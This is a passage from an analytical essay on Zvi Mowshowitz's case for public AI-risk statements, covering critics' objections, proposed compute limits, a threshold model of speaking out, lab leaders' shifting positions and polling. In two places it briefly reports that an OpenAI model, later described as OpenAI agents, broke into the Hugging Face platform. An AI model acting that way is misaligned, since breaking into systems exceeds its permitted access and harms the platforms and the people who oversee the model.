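Tegmark also argued that AI research deserved rules like those for research on dangerous pathogens. He was not answering Ball's claim that testing requires a monopoly, but the comparison bears on it, because several countries independently run high-security laboratories where biologists study such pathogens with prior approval. But Tegmark also thought losing control of a single superintelligence would be "game over". If one leak is enough to cause that, every additional laboratory adds to the danger, and a cautious government would want very few of them, which moves back towards the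 monopoly Ball disliked.

Ball's alternative, letting standards grow gradually out of experience and lawsuits, also has a weakness. He conceded that lawsuits are useless if everyone is dead and a poor remedy for damage larger than any company could pay for. When Tegmark asked whether Ball's standards might arrive only after superintelligence, he answered, "Maybe. Yes." Mowshowitz welcomed the practical, incremental work Ball preferred but did not expect it to be enough, and he saw no reason why it should crowd out discussion of bolder action.

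### Whether there is a third option

Mowshowitz's main complaint was that Ball and Krishnan offered only two choices: build superintelligence as soon as it becomes possible, or create a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. He did not believe these were the only options, though he didn't describe a third. He thought that forbidding people to oppose the first until they had endorsed the second was a poor way to look for others.

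*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would forbid training runs that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would help find existing chips, inspectors would check how owners used them, and members would outlaw research that brought superintelligence closer.

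The proposal directly answers one of Ball's claims. The coalition would not build a superintelligence, so governments could enforce a prohibition for decades without creating the sanctioned institution he describes. The coalition would still be very powerful. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the current course carries more. They also leave Ball's question about evidence for later, since somebody would eventually have to decide that the technology was safe enough to build.

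Mowshowitz took the danger of enforcement more seriously in 2023 than he did in his reply to Ball. In his post on the pause letter that year, he listed among the reasonable objections that government enforcement would require "extreme dystopian nightmares" and would lock in the current winners. He agreed, and wrote that he had no idea how to avoid the nightmares. He thought the pause avoided this problem because companies would agree to it among themselves, so no government would have to enforce it at first. The 2025 signatories asked for a prohibition, so he could not defend their statement on the same grounds.

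### Opposing an outcome before agreeing on a plan

In October 2025, Mowshowitz defended the statement mainly by arguing that people may oppose an outcome before they agree how to prevent it. He described the statement as creating common knowledge around common-sense thinking, not as a request for a particular detailed policy.

He had used the same defence in March 2023 for the pause letter, which he had declined to sign. Critics, including the economist Tyler Cowen, had complained that the letter did not explain what would follow the pause. Mowshowitz answered that early-stage proposals never come with such detail, and that if people sign only when they agree with every future step, "your kind can't coordinate, and won't." He compared Cowen's demand to refusing to call for a ceasefire until both sides had agreed on new trade terms and border policing.

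The comparison works best when stopping is easy and the hard questions come later. Two armies know how to stop shooting, but with superintelligence, getting everyone to stop is itself the hard part. The 2025 signatories also asked for a prohibition, so they named a means as well as an outcome. A person could oppose building superintelligence under present conditions and still think a legal ban would do more harm than good. For that person, Ball's questions about enforcement are a reason not to sign. Labenz, who signed, conceded that Ball had a point about how hard it would be to turn the statement into effective policy.

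In July 2026 Ball, by then at OpenAI, joined more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies in asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In a passage Mowshowitz quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), Ball wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but he was sure that people needed to work out in advance how to do it, and he thought it negligent not to.

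The signatories did not yet ask any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that those he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Ball still did not support the 2025 statement, since he was asking for the means to slow down before any decision to use them. But he now accepted that a government might need such means, and Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request.

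### Whether a prohibition would change anything soon

Mowshowitz also told the critics that they had little to lose in the near term. He wrote that the loudest critics strongly believed nobody would build superintelligence within the next few years, so no reasonable implementation would pause or substantially affect AI development during that time.

This is a fair reply to Krishnan but a weaker one to Ball. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in September 2025, Ball put the chance of something he would call superintelligence within 20 years at "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%". It could still be several years away. But Ball's complaint was that a badly drafted law would also stop useful systems, and he expected some of those by about 2030.

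The argument also depends on the wrong people's expectations. The beliefs of the officials who enforce the prohibition matter, and those officials would need a margin of safety because nobody knows in advance which training run will go too far. Scher and colleagues set their training limit at 10²⁴ operations for this reason. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale. Mowshowitz might call this version unreasonable, but Scher and colleagues share much of his fear and present it as what the prohibition could look like in practice.

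The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, one of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, added that many experts considered an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, plausible within two years. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033, and warn that substantially superhuman AI could follow within months or a few years.

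If the shorter of these estimates are right, Mowshowitz's rule could soon apply. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of superintelligence within two years is 35 percent, and that each of ten training runs has the same chance p of producing it. Then (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.65, so p is about 4 percent. Mowshowitz never said what counts as a "substantial" chance, but someone who fears that superintelligence would probably kill everyone could hardly ignore a 4 percent chance of creating it.

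His phrase "proximate cause" raises another difficulty. One reader who had signed the statement wanted it to cover AGI too. He argued that nobody can know a project will produce AGI but not superintelligence, since a machine as capable as a person could, with more hardware, think faster or run many copies of itself. Another reader sympathised but thought too few people would agree to stop AGI, which would defeat the statement's purpose of creating common knowledge.

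That may be a good reason for the wording, but the first reader's worry matters more if companies are close to automating AI research. If the automated systems then designed a superintelligence, training those systems would arguably be only an indirect cause of it, so a strict reading of Mowshowitz's rule would permit the training. Scher and colleagues would halt development before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research.

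In October 2025 Mowshowitz had written about the next few quiet years, but by July 2026 he was less relaxed about the time available. An OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his post on the employees' letter, he wrote that before the break-in he would have called a forced general slowdown premature, though he already wanted individual laboratories to pause if they could not meet safety requirements. Afterwards he thought that OpenAI in particular might need to halt work to fix severe problems, and that the field was "at or nearing a critical point".

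## How he thinks statements change public debate, and the evidence

Mowshowitz's case for signing statements rests on creating common knowledge and doesn't depend on changing anyone's mind. In his October 2025 post, he wrote that people needed common knowledge that creating a superintelligence under present conditions is unacceptable, which "we very clearly do not yet have". His posts imply a sequence by which such knowledge would lead to safer policy, though he never laid it out in order.

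Mowshowitz's account starts with people who worry about AI in private but keep quiet because they expect colleagues to think them odd. An organiser writes a sentence mild enough for most of them to sign and publishes the names together, which makes the worry common knowledge among them. Speaking up is then easier because they can point to the list. Once enough people are speaking up, politicians can propose measures without looking eccentric.

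Mowshowitz nearly described the middle of this sequence in his March 2023 post on the pause letter. "The biggest barrier to coordination is often having no faith in others," he wrote. He valued the proposed pause almost entirely as a symbol. He thought six months without a new training run would barely slow progress, but that laboratories that had cooperated once would find it easier to cooperate again.

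### A threshold example

The following example uses illustrative numbers that are not Mowshowitz's, and it follows a kind of model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978. In the example, 100 AI researchers all fear extinction and differ only in how many others must be speaking publicly before they will.

| Researchers | Will speak once this many others do |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 15 | 10 |
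| 30 | 20 |
| 30 | 50 |
| 20 | 90 |

At first only five people speak. The next group will speak only once ten people have, so nobody else joins, even though all 100 agree. Then someone circulates a one-sentence statement. Signing it takes less courage than giving an interview, so five members of the second group sign along with the original five. Those ten public names bring in the rest of the group, which makes 20. Those 20 bring in the next 30, and the resulting 50 bring in 30 more. The count stops at 80, without anyone having changed their opinion about AI.

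The outcome is fragile. If the third group had needed 25 others instead of 20, the count would have stopped at 20, and the same statement would have looked like a failure. The process can also reverse. If the third group falls silent because their employers now want favours from the government, 50 people are left speaking. Each of the last 30 to join then sees only 49 others and drops out too, so the count falls back to 20. The old signatures are still on the website, but people judge the risk of speaking by what their colleagues are saying now.

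In the model, people keep quiet because they fear standing out. A reader of the October 2025 post instead attributed public indifference to exhaustion after some 20 years of warnings that one thing after another would end the world. The reader expected people to ignore this warning too until AI caused a real catastrophe. If that is right, another list of names will achieve little, because people already know that experts are worried, and they have stopped listening.

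Some anecdotal evidence supports the last step, from public feeling to policy. Kokotajlo recalled hearing colleagues at OpenAI say that "we need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and not let the company build it. This is one man's memory, but it suggests that some people at OpenAI thought public opposition could stop them.

### Who opens the window

Mowshowitz usually describes the effect of such statements in terms of "common knowledge". His round-up on the extinction statement quotes Christopher Manning of Stanford, who placed most people in AI in a "quiet middle" between two loud groups, one preoccupied with extinction and the other with present harms. The round-up's mention of the Overton window comes in the next quotation, from Sherjil Ozair, who was then at DeepMind. Ozair wrote that AI regulation had been considered a crazy idea a few years earlier.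 He was amused to see people scrambling for "the comfortable and respectable center" while ridiculing those who had opened the window and so made that centre possible.

Mowshowitz shared Ozair's complaint. He compared the situation to Covid and warned people who had raised the alarm early that others would "adopt your old position" and treat them as crazy for having held it too soon. In the threshold example, the first five speakers take the largest risk and the last 30 take almost none, so there is no reason to expect the people who earned the credit to get it. Paul Crowley, whom Mowshowitz also quoted, was more optimistic. He thought the statement was strong enough that people who had answered the idea of extinction with "snark and belittling" would need a new approach.

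### The statement he thinks backfired

Mowshowitz does not think every statement helps. In October 2025 he recalled that he had called the pause letter "deeply flawed" and declined to sign it, but had at first been happy that it existed. He wrote that this reaction "was a mistake."

His March 2023 post was more favorable to the pause letter than he remembered. He wrote that he was "positive about the letter", was glad people were signing it, and would be "thrilled" if the pause happened, though he didn't expect it to. He found "important flaws", mainly the burden of proof and the mixing of job losses with extinction. But he thought it "better to be the one in the arena", and praised the letter's supporters for saying what they wanted without worrying about offending the wrong people.

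He had also heard warnings that the letter might do harm. Leopold Aschenbrenner feared that asking for a pause so early was crying wolf and would interfere with later alarms. Eth thought the petition, as executed, was a mistake. Mowshowitz replied that no community should have a veto over such things. He added that if the organisers had circulated a draft for comment, it would have leaked and opponents would have attacked it before anyone signed.

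By 2025 he believed that the pause letter had weakened the impact of the extinction statement. He also believed that opponents had for years used the letter "as a club" against anyone who said that future AI might be dangerous, claiming that such a person must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now. He said this claim was usually false.

He gave no examples, but Krishnan's "Stop AI" label for the 2025 statement is one. Jean-Pierre provided another when she attributed the extinction statement to Musk, apparently confusing it with the pause letter, which he did sign.

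It is less clear that the pause letter weakened the extinction statement, which still attracted the heads of AI laboratories, front-page coverage and serious questions at the White House. The letter may even have helped, since a sentence about priorities looks moderate beside a demand to halt. Even without the letter, critics could have caricatured everyone else using Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which was better material for that purpose. It appeared the same week as the letter and argued that a six-month pause was woefully insufficient.

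The chief executives' signatures made the extinction statement credible in 2023, but they also made it sound plausible that large AI companies wanted safety regulation for their own benefit. Vice President JD Vance raised this suspicion at an international summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, people should ask whether it benefits them or the incumbent. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Mowshowitz called the claim false, because OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had consistently fought the relevant regulations in public and in private.

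### Signatories who went quiet

Mowshowitz's other worry is that signatures lose their force when the signers later behave differently. In October 2025 he wrote about "how much worse many people have gotten on AI risk" since the extinction statement, and thought it would be interesting to ask them to reaffirm it. He didn't name anyone in that passage, but he had discussed several of them earlier that year.

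The Paris summit was the latest in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where governments including China's signed a declaration acknowledging that AI carried serious risks. The extinction statement may have helped bring about that first meeting. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak responded to the statement by saying the government was "looking very carefully at this", although he had already raised the subject with AI companies and at the G7.

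At the Paris summit, Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the closing statement sidelined the most serious risks. Mowshowitz quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion: "So we're not allowed to talk about these things now." If so, the Overton window had narrowed again among governments, even though nobody had withdrawn their signature from the 2023 statement.

The three laboratory heads responded differently to the summit. Amodei called it a missed opportunity and asked for "greater focus and urgency" on several topics, including AI's risks. Mowshowitz thought this far too mild because he believed governments had begun tearing down the basis for cooperation. Hassabis described the discussions as "really useful" and briefly mentioned mitigating the risks. Mowshowitz read that as "very politely screaming that the house is on fire". He was harshest about Altman, who had published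 an essay that week. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Altman knew that charging ahead unsafely would be unpopular but intended to do it anyway, because otherwise authoritarians would win.

On this evidence, only Altman had clearly got worse. Amodei was still raising the alarm, and Mowshowitz thinks Hassabis remained afraid but found that saying so had drawbacks.

The evidence about Altman is stronger because he testified to the Senate twice, two years apart. In May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, he said that government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks" of increasingly powerful systems (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). He favoured an agency that could grant and revoke licences. In May 2025 he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong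 (2025), in *Transcript*, described the hearing as a notable shift in posture for Altman and some other industry leaders.

In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Mowshowitz called this the final form of Altman's "pivot to jingoism" and accused him of opposing all meaningful regulation while acting as if AI had no major downsides. He counted almost no mentions of catastrophic risk at the hearing and none of extinction.

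The charge is a little too strong. Altman told Senator Brian Schatz that "some policy is good", though he had become more afraid that it could go too far, and he agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should be based on risk. He also hadn't contradicted the extinction statement he signed, which didn't ask for licences. Wildeford's main guess was that Altman was representing his business and adapting to the political mood, which had changed with the government. That would fit the threshold example, in which people stop speaking out when the consequences for them get worse, but don't change their beliefs.

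Asking signatories to reaffirm the statement could partly show whether their beliefs or their circumstances had changed. A signatory who refused might have stopped worrying or might fear annoying the White House, and one who agreed would again have committed to very little. It could also do harm, because if half the original signatories declined, their retreat would become common knowledge too.

### The 2026 proposals for limits

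Altman changed his tone again on 30 November 2026. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control was the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted AI laboratories to agree on the limits.

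Their proposal would set "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next word in a text.

Altman added in a post that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and as human capabilities grew. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the proposal, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair worry about limits that the builders can raise, but requiring them to demonstrate safeguards first would still constrain them if someone else judged the demonstration.

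Like the 2025 superintelligence statement, the proposal makes progress depend on safety. But Altman and Brockman assume that companies will build superintelligence and ask how far it should go, whereas the statement's signatories wanted nobody to begin until its conditions were met. The proposal's two principles also include nothing like the statement's requirement of strong public buy-in.

On the same day, Amodei published an essay calling for a "speed limit" on AI development (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment, and that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* (2026) that Amodei had also listed five things that AI legislation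 needs to include.

Two of the three laboratory heads who signed in 2023 were therefore asking for limits in public again. Crediting the signatures for this would be a mistake. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, found that the questions at an October conference of AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders felt notably more urgent than in previous years. He attributed the change to the fallout from the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face and to recent blog posts from AI companies, and did not mention either statement.

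Mowshowitz had expected something like this. After the Paris summit he wrote that if governments did act, it would "probably be in the wake of some new crisis", and that the reaction was unlikely to be wise. That would give statements a smaller role than the full sequence suggests. In a crisis people look for an explanation and a remedy, and they can use ones that respectable people have already endorsed. So a statement may seem to have no effect for years and then matter a good deal, which makes its influence very hard to demonstrate.

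The laboratories' new caution did not reassure Mowshowitz about their direction. *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), published four days after the OpenAI proposal, discusses "handoverism", or planning to let AIs take charge. He wrote that most AI companies and their leaders knew people didn't want this but had nothing better to offer: "The Plan is No Plan." The only alternative he knew of that wasn't at least as doomed was not to build superintelligent AI.

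He also discussed the computer scientist Boaz Barak's plan to keep humans in control by using AI to monitor other AI. Mowshowitz observed that even this plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak did not know a good way to set or enforce one. Anyone proposing limits on superintelligence also has to work out how to set and enforce them.

### Negative polarization

Ball had warned that campaigning about AI could cause negative polarization, in which people take a position because their political opponents hold the opposite one. If voters came to see fear of superintelligence as a left-wing cause, for example, conservatives might reject safety measures they would otherwise have accepted.

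Mowshowitz called Ball's warning "an important public service" and Ball a worthy opponent, someone who sees the world differently but wants good outcomes. He thought some people were deliberately trying to polarise the issue. In his account, they claim that anyone who says superintelligence will probably kill everyone forces them to fight every safety measure on principle. "They are trying to make those the rules," he wrote. He did not think it reasonable, or "good decision theory", to respond by keeping quiet and working only on small improvements.

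The decision theory argument is that giving in to threats encourages more of them. If a shopkeeper pays a man who threatens to break his window, the man will come back, and so will his friends. They have less reason to threaten a shopkeeper who never pays. Similarly, if people stop warning about extinction whenever opponents threaten to politicise the issue, opponents learn that the tactic works.

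This is a good answer to people who polarise on purpose, but it doesn't apply to ordinary voters who dislike whatever the other party likes. They aren't making a threat, so firmness won't discourage them. A speaker who wants their support has to consider how they will react.

His answer is also in tension with his verdict on the pause letter. If opponents "use everything as ammunition", they would have found other ammunition without the letter, so their use of it is a weak reason to regret it. The best way to reconcile the two is to distinguish a belief from a demand. Mowshowitz is willing to accept political damage for saying that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, because he believes it. Most of the people whom critics attacked over the pause letter had never wanted the pause, so they were attacked for someone else's demand.

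The organisers of the 2025 statement tried to reduce the danger by recruiting from both parties, and a list that includes Bannon and Rice is hard to dismiss as partisan. One reader had predicted in March 2023 that AI would become politically polarised by the end of the year. The general public had still not polarised by mid-2025, when the Pew Research Center found that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI.

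### What the polls measure

Mowshowitz reported that the Future of Life Institute's polling showed "64% agreement" with the 2025 statement, against 5 percent for the status quo. The institute had surveyed 2,000 American adults shortly before the launch, but had not asked them about the text people signed. The 64 percent combines people who thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable and people who thought nobody ever should. The 5 percent favoured fast, unregulated development, and the remaining 31 percent took neither position.

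Respondents could choose the majority option without endorsing a legal prohibition, and that option did not mention scientific consensus or public buy-in. It also required proof, so some of the 64 percent wanted a stricter standard than Mowshowitz does, since he thinks proof is impossible. The poll is good evidence that few Americans want companies to race ahead, but weaker evidence that Americans support the statement itself.

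The research group Rethink Priorities put the extinction statement itself to about 2,400 American adults in early June 2023, within days of its release. Nearly six in ten agreed with it and about a quarter disagreed. This shows that many people could accept the statement, as the organisers intended, but not that the signatures persuaded anybody. The 61 percent in the earlier poll that CAIS cited suggests that a majority was already worried.

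Looking for an effect over time requires asking the same question repeatedly. Pew has asked Americans for several years whether they are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and was still about half in 2024 and June 2025.

The 14-point jump came over a period that included both 2023 statements, but also the arrival of GPT-4 and the spread of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released at the end of November 2022. Millions of people were using a chatbot for the first time, and news coverage of AI was heavy. The series cannot separate these causes. Public concern lasted in the later figures, but it was evidently not enough to keep the subject on the political agenda. Between Altman's two Senate appearances, the discussion moved from restraining AI to building it faster, and in May 2025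 a House committee proposed barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years.

These polls also measure private opinion, which is the wrong thing for testing Mowshowitz's idea. If a statement works by creating common knowledge, private opinion could stay the same, as it did among the 100 researchers, but people should change their estimates of how many others agree with them and become more willing to say what they think. A researcher could test this by showing the list of signatories to a random half of a group of AI engineers or congressional staff, then asking everyone what share of their colleagues worry about extinction and whether they would raise the subject at work. If seeing the list raised their estimates and made them more willing to raise the subject, without changing their own fear of extinction, that would be direct evidence that statements work by creating common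 knowledge.
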